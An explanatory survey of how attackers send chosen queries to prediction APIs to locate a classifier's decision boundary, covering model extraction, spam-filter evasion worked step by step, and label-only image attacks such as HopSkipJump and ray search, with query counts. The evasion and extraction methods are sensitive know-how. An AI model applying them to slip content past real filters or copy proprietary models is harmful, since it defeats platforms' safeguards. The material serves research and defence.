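# How attackers use chosen queries to locate a classifier's decision boundary, and what this means for prediction APIs

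## Classifiers behind an API, decision boundaries and learning by asking

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or legitimate for an email, or normal or fraudulent for a card payment. Training a good one takes data and money, and companies that have done it often sell access to the classifier while keeping the numbers that define it on their own servers. Customers send inputs over the internet and receive answers. In a query attack, the attacker uses only this access, sending chosen inputs and working out from the answers where the label switches from one class to another. That can be enough to get a forbidden input past the classifier, build a working copy of it, or recover the hidden numbers. Many of the methods come from active learning, a branch of machine learning that began with the harmless problem of how to use a small labelling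 budget well.

### A filter with two features

Suppose a spam filter measures *s*, the share of a message's words that appear on a list of sales words, and *c*, the share of its letters that are capitals. The filter computes 2*s* + *c* and labels the message spam if the result exceeds 0.8. A chatty note with *s* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.1 scores 0.3, so the filter lets it through. An advertisement with *s* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.4 scores 1.4, so the filter labels it spam.

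The multipliers 2 and 1 are the filter's weights, and the weights and the threshold 0.8 are its parameters. Real filters use far more features, but many have had this same form. In *Adversarial Learning*, an early study of how spammers can probe filters, Lowd and Meek (2005) wrote it as *w*·*x* > *T*, with a weight for every feature, and noted that the popular naive Bayes filters are a special case.

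Each possible message is a point in a square, with *s* running across and *c* running up. The line 2*s* + *c* = 0.8 separates spam from legitimate mail. This line is the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the label changes. The direction perpendicular to it is called the boundary normal. Here the normal runs two steps across for every step up, in the same proportions as the weights. A classifier with a flat boundary is called a linear classifier, or halfspace. A neural network's boundary bends, but a small enough patch of it usually looks flat.

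Multiplying 2, 1 and 0.8 by ten doesn't change any message's label. So even when labels determine the boundary completely, they determine the weights only up to a common factor.

A prediction API takes an input and returns a model's output without revealing the model's parameters. Cloud companies sell this access as "machine learning as a service" and typically charge by the query, as *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes. A query is one input together with the answer returned.

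### What the attacker knows, sees and pays

To interpret a claim that an attack works, readers need to know what the attacker had to begin with. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. Query attacks differ most in what the attacker knows.

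*Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (2020) separates knowledge of the task from knowledge of the deployed model. A spammer with a folder of old emails, who knows what spam and ordinary mail look like, has knowledge of the task. Knowing that the filter is linear and uses sales words and capitals as features is knowledge of the model, which is much harder to get. Lowd and Meek assume that the attacker knows the list of features, can build a message with any feature values, and starts with two messages, one that the filter blocks and one that it lets through. The starting messages are a modest assumption, but Lowd and Meek call the knowledge of features an idealisation, since a real spammer would have to guess them.

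Other papers make different assumptions about what the attacker knows and can do. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the attacker knows the model family (say, "linear with 50 features") and has a maximum number of queries, but has no information about what typical inputs look like. *Navigating the Deep* (2025), which tries to recover the weights of deep neural networks, assumes that the attacker knows the network's architecture, can submit any list of numbers as an input, and receives the complete raw output computed in 64-bit arithmetic. A spam filter that only delivers a message or bins it reveals much less than that raw output.

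An API that returns only the predicted class gives label-only, or hard-label, access, and with two classes each answer carries at most one bit. Many APIs add a confidence score, a number that shows how strongly the model favours the label, so a spammer can tell a message that barely failed from one that failed by a wide margin. Some also offer a counterfactual explanation, a nearby input that would have received a different decision ("this message would have passed with fewer capitals"), which gives the attacker a point on the other side of the boundary. In 2019, Chandrasekaran and colleagues compared the services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft and found that all three returned scores for ordinary classification models. Label-only access is the hardest case for the attacker, and any attack that works there also works against an API that returns more, because the attacker can ignore the extra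 information.

The same comparison listed the price of a single online prediction as $0.0001 from Amazon and $0.0005 from Microsoft, so a thousand queries to Amazon cost ten cents. These prices deter only the most wasteful attacks, but the number of queries also matters because a provider can watch the traffic and cut off a customer whose queries look odd. Researchers therefore use the number of queries as the standard measure of an attack's efficiency.

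### Three things an attacker may want

An attacker's smallest goal is evasion, which means changing one input so that the classifier gives it the label the attacker wants. The spammer whose advertisement was blocked at *s* = 0.5, *c* = 0.4 wants a version that passes the filter and still sells. To make one, they only have to find a stretch of the decision boundary close to that advertisement.

A more ambitious attacker tries to copy the whole model, which is called model extraction. The attacker sends queries to the target and trains another model, the surrogate, on the answers. A surrogate can be judged by its accuracy, meaning how often it gives the true label, or by its fidelity, meaning how often it agrees with the target, mistakes included. These measures conflict on inputs the target gets wrong. Suppose the target is a spam filter that wrongly blocks a certain newsletter. An attacker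 who wants a free spam filter would prefer an accurate copy that lets the newsletter through, while one who wants to study the target's weak spots would prefer a faithful copy that also blocks it.

The third goal is to recover the weights, though for neural networks researchers usually settle for something slightly weaker. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) defines functionally equivalent extraction as producing a copy that gives the same output as the target on every possible input. As the factor of ten above showed, such a copy does not need identical weights. *Navigating the Deep* relaxes the definition further and requires only that the relative error be small on all but a small fraction of inputs. Equivalence on every input is much harder to reach than high fidelity on typical inputs. It takes methods built for one particular kind of model, while fidelity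 and accuracy mostly need only ordinary training on the target's answers.

Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, note that an attacker can use an extracted model to craft inputs that fool the original. For example, a spammer with an accurate copy of a filter can test thousands of wordings on the copy and send only the promising ones to the real filter.

### Ways of getting labels

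In passive learning, the usual kind, the learner receives a set of labelled examples that it didn't choose. In active learning, the learner chooses which inputs to have labelled, with the aim of needing fewer labels. The source of the labels, whether a person, an experiment or a program, is called an oracle.

The most common version is pool-based selection, in which the learner picks queries from a fixed collection of unlabelled inputs. Dasgupta, in *Two faces of active learning*, describes the usual procedure. The learner gets labels for a few random inputs and fits a classifier to them. It then asks for the label of the unlabelled input closest to the classifier's boundary, refits, and repeats. The classifier already gets most inputs far from the boundary right, so labelling them would be a waste. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, illustrates the gain with 400 points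 in two overlapping clouds. A classifier trained on 30 randomly selected points reached an accuracy of 0.7, and one trained on 30 points chosen by the learner reached 0.9. On real text, sorting baseball posts from hockey posts, the gap after 30 labels was smaller, with accuracies of 0.73 for random selection and 0.81 for chosen queries.

Querying near the current boundary can also leave the learner with a worse boundary than necessary. Dasgupta describes inputs on a line in four clusters, with 90 per cent of them in the two outermost. The early random labels probably all come from these big clusters, so the first boundary falls in the middle, and the learner keeps querying the same small cluster. It never queries the part of the other small cluster that it has mislabelled, and its error settles at 5 per cent although another boundary would give 2.5 per cent.

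In query synthesis, also called membership query learning, the learner may invent any input it likes. This is the more powerful arrangement, but it had a bad reputation for years, for a reason that bears directly on prediction APIs. In *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, Baum and Lang tested such an algorithm with another neural network as the oracle. The target networks had 200 hidden units, internal components that each draw one flat boundary through the input space, and the algorithm located at least 197 of them in each of five trials. Baum and Lang then tried handwritten digits, with people supplying the labels, and the project failed. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997) report in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* that the algorithm's typical query was a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, which people labeled very inconsistently.

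The trouble lay with the human labellers, because an efficient learner queries inputs near the boundary, where people have no settled opinion. A deployed classifier labels every well-formed input, even blurs and gibberish, and returns the same label each time unless its owner adds randomness. It is also available at any hour, and each query costs a fraction of a cent. Settles had already identified automated oracles as the promising case for query synthesis, citing a laboratory robot that designed and ran its own yeast experiments at a hundredth of the cost of randomly generated ones. A prediction API is an automated oracle that anyone with an account can use, which is why Chandrasekaran and colleagues could treat model extraction as a form of query synthesis. Pool-based selection remains useful to attackers who already have realistic inputs, particularly for images, where most invented inputs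 are noise.

The phrase "adversarial active learning" also refers to work on active learning with hostile data or labellers. For example, in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed poisoned images to look uncertain so that the learner would pick them for labelling. The phrase is also used for active learning that picks its samples using generative networks or adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong). In *Adversarial Active Learning for Deep Networks*, Ducoffe and Precioso (2018) used adversarial examples to estimate each sample's distance from the boundary.

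### Ten queries against a thousand

An example with one varying feature shows how much choosing the queries helps the attacker. If the share of capitals stays at *c* = 0.1 and only the share of sales words, *s*, varies, the filter's rule becomes 2*s* + 0.1 > 0.8, so the label switches at *s* = 0.35. The attacker knows only that a message with *s* = 0 passes and one with *s* = 1 does not.

An attacker can use binary search to find the value of *s* at which the classifier's answer switches from legitimate to spam. The first query, *s* = 0.5, returns spam, so the switch lies below 0.5. The second, 0.25, returns legitimate, so the switch lies between 0.25 and 0.5. The next two queries, 0.375 and 0.3125, return spam and legitimate. Either answer halves the interval, so after ten queries it runs from about 0.3496 to 0.3506, a width of 1/1,024, or just under 0.001.

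A passive learner gets messages whose values of *s* fall at random between 0 and 1, and nearly all of them are useless. Once a message at 0.5 is known to be spam, another at 0.9 adds no information. Locating the switch to within 0.001 from above requires a message between 0.350 and 0.351, and each message has a one in a thousand chance of landing there. After 1,000 messages, there is still a 37 per cent chance (0.999 to the power 1,000) that none has landed there. Getting that chance below 5 per cent takes about 3,000 messages.

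Write ε for the error the learner will tolerate. Binary search needs about log₂(1/ε) labels and passive learning needs on the order of 1/ε:

| Error ε | Chosen queries | Random labelled points, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | 20 | 1,000,000 |

Locating the boundary to one more decimal place takes three or four more queries with binary search, but a passive learner needs ten times as many points.

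The search works with any number of features. If two inputs have different labels, the boundary must cross the straight line between them somewhere, and the label of the midpoint shows which half is sure to contain a crossing. Baum and Lang's algorithm relies on this step. If the boundary crosses the line several times, the search finds only one crossing, so their method could overlook a few hidden units.

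For the two-feature filter, a second search at *c* = 0.5 finds the switch at *s* = 0.15. Two points determine a line, so about twenty queries reveal the whole boundary and the ratio of the weights to within one per cent. According to Chandrasekaran and colleagues' summary of the theory, learning a halfspace with *d* features to reach error ε takes on the order of *d*/ε labels with passive learning and *d* log(1/ε) with active learning, provided the inputs follow a reasonably well-behaved distribution. For 100 features and an error of 0.001, ignoring constants, passive learning needs 100,000 labels and active learning about 1,000.

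Noise can push the number of queries well above logarithmic. If even the best classifier in the family disagrees with some of the labels, Dasgupta shows that in the worst case, once the learner wants high precision, active learning reduces the number of labels needed by only a constant factor. This is a problem for people who use active learning to learn about the world, where labels near the boundary are often wrong. It matters much less to an attacker, who wants to learn the model's own labels, including its mistakes. If the API answers consistently and the attacker has guessed the right model family, there is no noise.

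The other is a rare class. A lecture based on Dasgupta's slides, *Active Learning*, gives an example in which the inputs lie on a circle and a straight boundary cuts off a sliver containing a fraction ε of them. Until a query lands in the sliver, every answer is the same, so there are no two differently labelled points to search between. Finding the sliver can take about 1/ε queries, whether or not they are chosen. If a filter blocked one input in 10,000, a stranger with no clue as to which would need thousands of queries to find a blocked input, but a spammer whose advertisement has just bounced already has one.

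## Finding an input that the classifier lets through

For a linear filter, a few binary searches are enough to turn a blocked message into one that passes and is close to the best possible disguise. No such guarantee exists for neural networks, but on standard image benchmarks the best label-only attacks now succeed with anywhere from a few dozen to several thousand queries, depending on how small the change must be and whether the attacker wants a particular wrong label. Those totals count all queries equally, which is a poor assumption when the attacker can lose their account over a blocked input.

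### The cheapest message that passes

To say what counts as a good disguise, Lowd and Meek give the attacker an adversarial cost function, which assigns each possible input a number for how much worse it serves the attacker than the original. The original advertisement costs nothing. In a linear cost function, every feature has a price per unit of change, and the cost of a message *x* is

*a*(*x*) = Σᵢ *a*ᵢ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢᴬ|

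where *x*ᴬ is the original advertisement and *a*ᵢ is the price of feature *i*. Removing the product's name would be expensive, while removing a stray exclamation mark would cost next to nothing. If every price is 1, the cost is uniform and simply adds up the changes.

The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any input that the classifier lets through. Lowd and Meek call the task of finding an input with this cost adversarial classifier reverse engineering, or ACRE. A family of classifiers is ACRE learnable, under a given family of cost functions, if some algorithm always finds an input of minimal cost within a limited number of queries. The limit is polynomial in the number of features and in the number of digits it takes to write down the classifier and the two starting inputs. If the algorithm may return an input that costs up to *k* times the minimum, the family is ACRE *k*-learnable.

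Evasion requires less than active learning in one respect, because an active learner has to get the labels right wherever inputs are common, whereas a spammer gains nothing from knowing how the filter treats birthday greetings. But evasion can also be impractical. Lowd and Meek give the example of a classifier that lets through only two inputs. An attacker who has the less desirable one can find the other only by a lucky guess or by trying an exponential number of possibilities.

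### A worked example with three features

Linear classifiers with continuous features are an easy case. Suppose the earlier spam filter, which uses the share of sales words *s* and the share of capitals *c*, gains a third feature *r*, the share of lines that quote an earlier email. Quoted lines are a sign of a real conversation, so they lower the score. The filter computes 2*s* + *c* − 1.5*r* and blocks anything above 0.8. The spammer knows the features but not the weights or the threshold. They start from the same blocked advertisement (*s* = 0.5, *c* = 0.4) and passing note (*s* = 0.1, *c* = 0.1) as before, both with *r* = 0.

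The algorithm first looks for two messages that differ in a single feature and lie on opposite sides of the boundary. The spammer turns the advertisement into the note one feature at a time, sending a query after each change. Lowering capitals to 0.1 leaves a score of 1.1, and the filter still blocks the message. Lowering sales words to 0.1 as well brings the score to 0.3, and the message passes. Only *s* changed in the last step, so sales words must have a positive weight. Lowd and Meek call a pair like the last two messages a sign witness. With *n* features, finding one takes at most *n* queries.

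A binary search between the two messages again finds the switch at *s* = 0.35. Since only the ratios of the weights matter, the spammer can set the weight of *s* to 1 and measure the other weights relative to it.

To do this, they lower *s* to 0.15, so the message passes with a margin of 0.2 in *s*. They then raise capitals until the filter blocks the message, which happens at *c* = 0.5. A rise of 0.4 in capitals therefore has the same effect as a rise of 0.2 in sales words, so capitals have a weight of 0.5. Adding quoted lines to this message never gets it blocked, so for *r* the spammer starts with a blocked message, at *s* = 0.55, and adds quoted lines until it passes at *r* ≈ 0.267. This gives a weight of −0.75. Lowd and Meek need only one reference message because they let features take any value, including negative ones. If no change to a feature flips the label, the algorithm sets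 its weight to zero.

The last step compares each feature's weight with the penalty for changing it. Suppose the spammer's penalty per unit of change is 5 for sales words, 2 for capitals and 2 for quoted lines.

| Feature | True weight | Weight found | Price per unit | Weight ÷ price | Change needed on its own | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales words | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 1.5 |
| Capitals | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | −0.6 (only 0.4 available) | 1.2 |
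| Quoted lines | −1.5 | −0.75 | 2 | 0.375 | +0.4 | 0.8 |

Quoted lines have the highest ratio of weight to price, so the spammer changes only that feature. One more search, starting from the original advertisement, finds that the message passes at *r* = 0.4. Splitting the change between features would cost more, because every other feature has a higher price per point of score removed. The whole attack takes about forty queries at a precision of 0.001. Each extra feature adds another search, and Lowd and Meek prove that the method gets within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimal cost for any ε the attacker chooses.

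### Words that are either present or absent

Real spam filters of that period mostly used Boolean features, such as whether a word appears in the message. The attacker can't use line searches on these features because they have no values between absent and present. Lowd and Meek show that even deciding whether a word can ever affect the label is NP-complete, so no efficient method is known for all cases. To see the effect of a word with a tiny weight, the attacker needs a message that scores almost exactly at the threshold. Building one out of words with fixed weights amounts to the subset sum problem, which is to pick numbers from a list that add up to a given total.

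A spammer can still limit how much the advertisement has to change without learning every weight. If every change counts equally, Lowd and Meek's algorithm starts from the message that passes and lists every difference between it and the advertisement. It undoes any difference it can while the message still passes. It also replaces two differences with a single new one where the message would still pass. When neither step is possible, the message has at most twice the minimum number of changes.

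To see why, suppose the current message has seven changes, the best message has three, and they have none in common. Call the drop in score needed to pass *U*. The three changes in the best message together lower the score by at least *U*, so the strongest of them lowers it by at least *U*/3. No single change can be removed from the current message, so any six of its seven changes lower the score by less than *U*. Those six make three pairs, and the weakest pair must lower it by less than *U*/3. Replacing that pair with the strongest change from the best message leaves a message that still passes, so the algorithm can't have finished.

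To test this, Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters, a naive Bayes model and a maximum entropy model, on 500,000 Hotmail messages that recipients had labelled by hand. The maximum entropy model tends to have more large weights. The filters had almost 290,000 features, but the simulated spammer could add or remove only words from one of three lists: 23,000 dictionary words, the 1,000 most common English words in the training data, or 1,000 random English words. Lowd and Meek ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and list.

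| Filter and word list | Median changes | Median cost relative to the minimum | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, dictionary | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes, common words | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Naive Bayes, random words | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Maximum entropy, dictionary | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maximum entropy, common words | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
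| Maximum entropy, random words | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

The disguises were much better than the theorem's factor of 2. The median was within 17 per cent of the minimum in every row, and the worst case was 50 per cent above it. But each query in this scenario is an email to a test account, and even the easiest row has a median of 9,000 emails. The table also leaves out the 16.3 per cent of naive Bayes runs and 27.6 per cent of maximum entropy runs that could not start because swapping words in the body of the message never produced a sign witness. Lowd and Meek point out that they designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse, and that a spammer who knows the domain could use far fewer queries.

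### Evading a boundary without learning it

For continuous features, Lowd and Meek's attacker learns the whole linear boundary and then uses it to evade the classifier. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues showed in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) that evasion takes less work than this. They studied classifiers for which either the blocked inputs or the passing inputs form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two points of the set stays inside it. Examples include linear classifiers, for which both sets are convex, a filter that blocks a message only if it breaks all of several linear rules, and an anomaly detector that passes everything within a fixed distance of normal traffic.

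Suppose the blocked set is convex. The messages that cost the spammer at most *C* form a diamond around the advertisement. At each corner, the spammer has raised or lowered a single feature until the cost reached *C*, so with *D* features there are 2*D* corners. If the filter blocks every corner, convexity means that it blocks the whole diamond, so any message that passes must cost more than *C*. If some corner passes, the spammer has a message that costs exactly *C*. The spammer therefore needs at most 2*D* queries to learn whether the minimal cost lies above or below *C*, and can run a binary search on *C*.

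With 100 features, an attacker who knows the minimal cost only to within a factor of 1,000 and wants to get within 10 per cent of it needs seven rounds, or at most 1,400 queries. Nelson and colleagues also give a refined version that searches deeply along one direction before checking the others. It takes on the order of *L* + √*L*·*D* queries, where *L* is the number of rounds, compared with *L*·*D* for Lowd and Meek's method on linear classifiers. No algorithm can guarantee success with fewer than *D* queries, or with fewer than *L*, so the refined version can be improved only a little.

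Learning a convex boundary in general can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features. Evasion takes fewer queries because the attacker doesn't need to know the whole boundary. After any series of queries, many boundaries still fit the classifier's answers. A learner must keep querying until the remaining candidates agree on most inputs, but an evader can stop once it has a message that is nearly the best one to send under every candidate, even if the candidates differ greatly on the far side of the blocked set.

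The corner test fails when the passing set is convex, as with the anomaly detector, because the diamond can touch that set along a face while every corner is still blocked. Nelson and colleagues instead use a random walk to sample points inside the passing set, cut away the part of the set farther from the target, and repeat. The number of queries is polynomial, but on the order of *D*⁵. For 100 features that is ten billion, ignoring constants and logarithms, so the result matters more as theory than as a threat.

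The number of queries also depends on how the attacker measures the size of a change. If the blocked set is convex and the attacker uses straight-line distance rather than the sum of the changes to each feature, near-optimal evasion can take exponentially many queries. Attacks on image classifiers usually use straight-line distance, and a neural network may have no convex class, so these attacks aren't guaranteed to find the smallest change.

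### HopSkipJump

Attackers evade image classifiers with adversarial examples, which are altered images that look almost the same as the originals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives a particular one. Researchers treat an image as a list of brightness values between 0 and 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for the ImageNet collection of photographs, has 150,528 of these values. The ℓ₂ distance between two images is the straight-line distance between their lists, and the ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. At this image size, an ℓ₂ distance of 10 means that each value typically changes by between 6 and 7 steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale.

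The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge published in 2018, showed that labels alone are enough to find such images. It starts from an image with the wrong label and tries small random moves that bring it closer to the original, keeping each move only if the label stays wrong. Getting to a small change reliably took more than 100,000 queries, partly because the attack made no use of the moves it discarded.

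Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used those discarded answers to estimate the boundary normal. Their attack, HopSkipJump, also starts from an image with the wrong label. In the untargeted version, this is the original blended with as much random noise as it takes to change the label. It then repeats a cycle:

1. Run a binary search on the line between the current image and the original, and stop just on the wrong-label side of the boundary.
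2. Query a batch of images around this point, each shifted by a tiny distance δ in a random direction. The batch has 100 images in the first round and grows with the square root of the round number.
3. Combine the labels into an estimate of the boundary normal.
4. Step along the normal, away from the original's class. The first step length to try is the current distance to the original divided by the square root of the round number. Halve it until the new image has the wrong label, and return to the binary search.

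Stepping away from the original's class helps the attack find a boundary point closer to the original. Suppose the original lies 3 units from a flat boundary, and the current image is on the boundary, 4 units to the side of the point nearest the original. The distance between them is 5. A step of 3 units along the normal, away from the original's class, puts the image 6 units from the original in the normal direction and still 4 units to the side. The straight line back to the original now crosses the boundary only 2 units to the side, about 3.6 units from the original. Progress stops when the line to the original runs along the normal, as it does at the nearest point of a flat boundary. Chen and colleagues prove that, given the true normal and suitable step sizes, the attack converges to a point with this property. On a curved boundary, that point may be only a local optimum.

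The estimate of the normal is an average. Let φ be +1 for an image with the wrong label and −1 for one with the original label, and let *u*₁, …, *u_B* be random directions of length 1. At a boundary point *x*, the estimate is

*v* = (1/*B*) Σᵢ φ(*x* + δ*u*ᵢ) *u*ᵢ

The boundary is almost flat at this scale, so a probe gets the wrong label if its direction leans towards the wrong-label side and the original label otherwise. Multiplying by φ reverses the directions of probes that got the original label, so every term in the sum leans along the normal. The sideways parts of the terms are equally likely to point either way, so they tend to cancel.

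We can check this on the two-feature spam filter, 2*s* + *c* > 0.8. Suppose an attacker starts from a message on the boundary and sends four probes, one each with slightly more sales words, fewer sales words, more capitals and fewer capitals. The filter blocks the two with more and passes the two with fewer. If each probe's direction is multiplied by +1 for a pass and −1 for a block, the average points towards fewer of both in equal measure, at 45 degrees to the *s* axis. The true normal is at 26.6 degrees. Adding four diagonal probes, which change both features at once, moves the estimate to 22.5 degrees, so eight labels reduce the error to about 4 degrees.

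With 150,528 dimensions, the estimate is much worse. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the *q* probes are at right angles to each other, the squared cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true direction averages (2(*q* − 1)/π + 1)/*d* in *d* dimensions. For 100 probes on an ImageNet image, the typical cosine is about 0.02, an angle of almost 89 degrees. This cosine is still about eight times what a single probe would give. It is enough for the attack to make progress, but only slowly, so it needs thousands of queries.

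The size of the probes involves a compromise. Chen and colleagues show that the cosine between the average estimate and the true normal is at least

1 − 9*L*²δ²*d*² / (8*g*²)

where *g* is the steepness of the classifier's internal score at the boundary and *L* limits how fast its gradient changes. Smaller probes thus reduce the error due to curvature. But a binary search never lands exactly on the boundary, and if δ is smaller than the remaining gap, nearly all the probes get the same label and carry no information. Chen and colleagues set δ to the current distance divided by *d*, and run the binary search to a much finer tolerance. They also subtract the average label from each φ, which reduces the noise when the probes split unevenly.

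On ImageNet, these probes are far smaller than one brightness step in an 8-bit image. The attack as Chen and colleagues tested it therefore depends on a classifier that accepts finer pixel values. An API that took only 8-bit image files would round the probes away, so an attacker would have to use larger ones and accept a worse estimate.

In untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50, a standard image network, HopSkipJump reached a median ℓ₂ distance of 9.75 after 1,000 queries, 2.30 after 5,000 and 0.84 after 20,000. The Boundary Attack's median was 31.95 after 5,000 queries and 2.71 after 20,000. In targeted attacks, which were much harder, HopSkipJump's median was 38.79 after 5,000 queries and 10.95 after 20,000. These ImageNet figures come from only 100 images.

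### Searching over directions

Ray search treats the same problem as a search over directions from the original image. For each direction θ, let *g*(θ) be the distance from the image to the first point in that direction with the wrong label. The closest adversarial example lies in the direction where *g*(θ) is smallest, so the attacker tries to minimise a numerical function, even though each query returns only a label.

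Measuring *g*(θ) takes a full binary search. The first attack of this kind, OPT, measured it for many slightly different directions in every round, which used up queries quickly. Its successor, Sign-OPT, only checks whether a new direction is better than the current one, which takes a single query. The attacker queries the point along the new direction at a distance equal to the current value of *g*. If the label there is wrong, the boundary in that direction is at least as close. Sign-OPT then averages random directions according to these yes-or-no answers, much as HopSkipJump averages its probes. The two attacks differ mainly in whether the attacker thinks of the search as moving a point along the boundary (HopSkipJump) or turning a ray (Sign-OPT).

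RayS, a ray search for ℓ∞ distance, does not use the averaging. It considers only directions that change every brightness value by the same amount, up or down. It starts by raising them all, then flips the sign for half the image at a time, then for a quarter, and so on, keeping each flip that brings the boundary closer. Most flips can each be ruled out with one query, and RayS runs a binary search only when a flip helps. This coarse search suits ℓ∞ distance because changing every value by the maximum amount gives the same distance as changing only one by that amount.

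### How many queries recent attacks need

Much of the recent progress has come from searching fewer dimensions or using outside knowledge. Xu and colleagues added momentum to Sign-OPT, so that each update also uses the trend of earlier ones, and tested the result, ARS-OPT, on 1,000 ImageNet images. In untargeted attacks on the network Inception-v4, which used larger images (268,203 values each), momentum alone made little difference. After 10,000 queries, the mean ℓ₂ distance was 9.30 for ARS-OPT, 8.79 for plain Sign-OPT and 11.65 for HopSkipJump. Momentum did help against a Swin Transformer, a newer type of network, where it reduced the mean distance from 9.90 to 7.21.

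Drawing the random directions from a space of only 9,408 dimensions had a larger effect. On Inception-v4, it reduced the distance after 10,000 queries to 3.92, as expected from a formula with *d* in the denominator. Guidance from two surrogate networks that the attacker already had reduced it to 3.05. After 2,000 queries, the distance was 9.91 with this guidance and 44.53 with HopSkipJump. An attacker with a good surrogate starts with a rough estimate of the boundary's normal and uses queries only to correct it.

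For ℓ∞ distance, the numbers are much lower. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, compared attacks on a ResNet-50, allowing each brightness value to change by up to 0.05, or about 13 of 255 steps. ADBA is a variant of RayS that compares two flips at the same distance and so avoids many binary searches. The paper's own attack, DPAttack, starts with a pattern based on the image's mix of coarse and fine detail, then flips patches that follow the pattern. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded within each limit.

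| Query limit | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0 | 16.5 | 22.5 | 55.0 |
| 100 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 49.5 | 66.0 |
| 200 | 17.5 | 51.0 | 71.0 | 75.0 |
| 1,000 | 20.5 | 89.5 | 93.5 | 97.5 |
| 5,000 | 21.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The HopSkipJump column looks wrong. In Chen and colleagues' tests on the same type of network, the median ℓ∞ distance after 5,000 queries was 0.017, so well over half of the attacks would have met a limit of 0.05. Liu and colleagues may have used a version tuned for ℓ₂ distance, or different settings. The more informative comparison, between RayS and its descendants, shows that a better starting direction matters most when queries are scarce. At 50 queries DPAttack succeeded more than twice as often as ADBA, but by 1,000 the gap was only four percentage points.

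Targeted attacks still need many queries because most directions never reach the target class. In *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), only 0.5 per cent of directions based on a random image of another class led to the target class on ImageNet, compared with 10 per cent of directions based on an image of the target class. The attack generates many varied directions from such images, tests each with one query, and passes the first successful one to RayS's search. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, it succeeded in 31.3 per cent of cases within 1,000 queries and 81.0 per cent within 5,000, at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.03. HopSkipJump succeeded in 51.8 per cent within 5,000.

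On ImageNet, the attack succeeded within 5,000 queries in 40.2 per cent of cases, even though it was allowed a coarse change of up to 0.2, or 51 brightness steps. Starting with 30 images of the target class instead of one raised the success rate to 77.4 per cent, and here this knowledge of the task helped more than extra queries.

All these figures are for networks with no special protection. Adversarial training, which includes adversarial examples in the training data, tends to move the boundary farther from ordinary images. Against a CIFAR-10 network trained this way, GuidedRay's success rate within 5,000 queries fell from 81.0 to 5.7 per cent. Raising the limit from 3,000 to 5,000 queries added less than one percentage point, so a lack of nearby adversarial examples seems to have limited the attack, rather than the number of queries. Untargeted attacks that are allowed to change the image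 more do better, and Liu and colleagues' best variant succeeded against an adversarially trained ImageNet network in 50.5 per cent of cases within 1,000 queries.

### When blocked queries cost more

So far every query has had the same price. That is right for an attacker who pays by the query and whom nobody is watching. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that it is wrong for classifiers whose job is to catch bad inputs. Someone who uploads a thousand holiday photos to a social network attracts no attention, but someone who uploads a few images that the filter blocks may lose their account. They call a query flagged if the classifier puts it in a forbidden class, and define the cost of an attack as

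cost = *Q*_total · *c*₀ + *Q*_flagged · *c*_flagged

where *Q*_total counts all queries, *Q*_flagged counts the flagged ones, *c*₀ is the basic price of a query and *c*_flagged is the extra price of being caught.

They then counted flagged queries for existing attacks on a ResNet-50. ImageNet has no forbidden classes, so they treated each image's original label as the one the attacker must avoid. The table shows the median number of queries each attack needed to reduce the median change to an ℓ₂ distance of 10 or an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255.

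| Attack | Distance | Total queries | Flagged queries | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | ℓ₂ | 9,731 | 4,975 | 51% |
| Boundary Attack | ℓ₂ | 4,555 | 3,843 | 84% |
| Sign-OPT | ℓ₂ | 2,873 | 1,528 | 53% |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ₂ | 1,752 | 953 | 54% |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ∞ | 3,591 | 1,789 | 50% |
| RayS | ℓ∞ | 328 | 244 | 74% |

At least half the queries in every attack were flagged. This is because a query is efficient when the attacker can't predict its result, and near the boundary that means it has about an even chance of being flagged. If each query cost a hundredth of a cent and each flagged query also forced the attacker to buy a new account for one dollar, HopSkipJump's 1,752 queries for the ℓ₂ attack would cost 18 cents, and replacing the accounts lost to its 953 flagged queries would cost $953.

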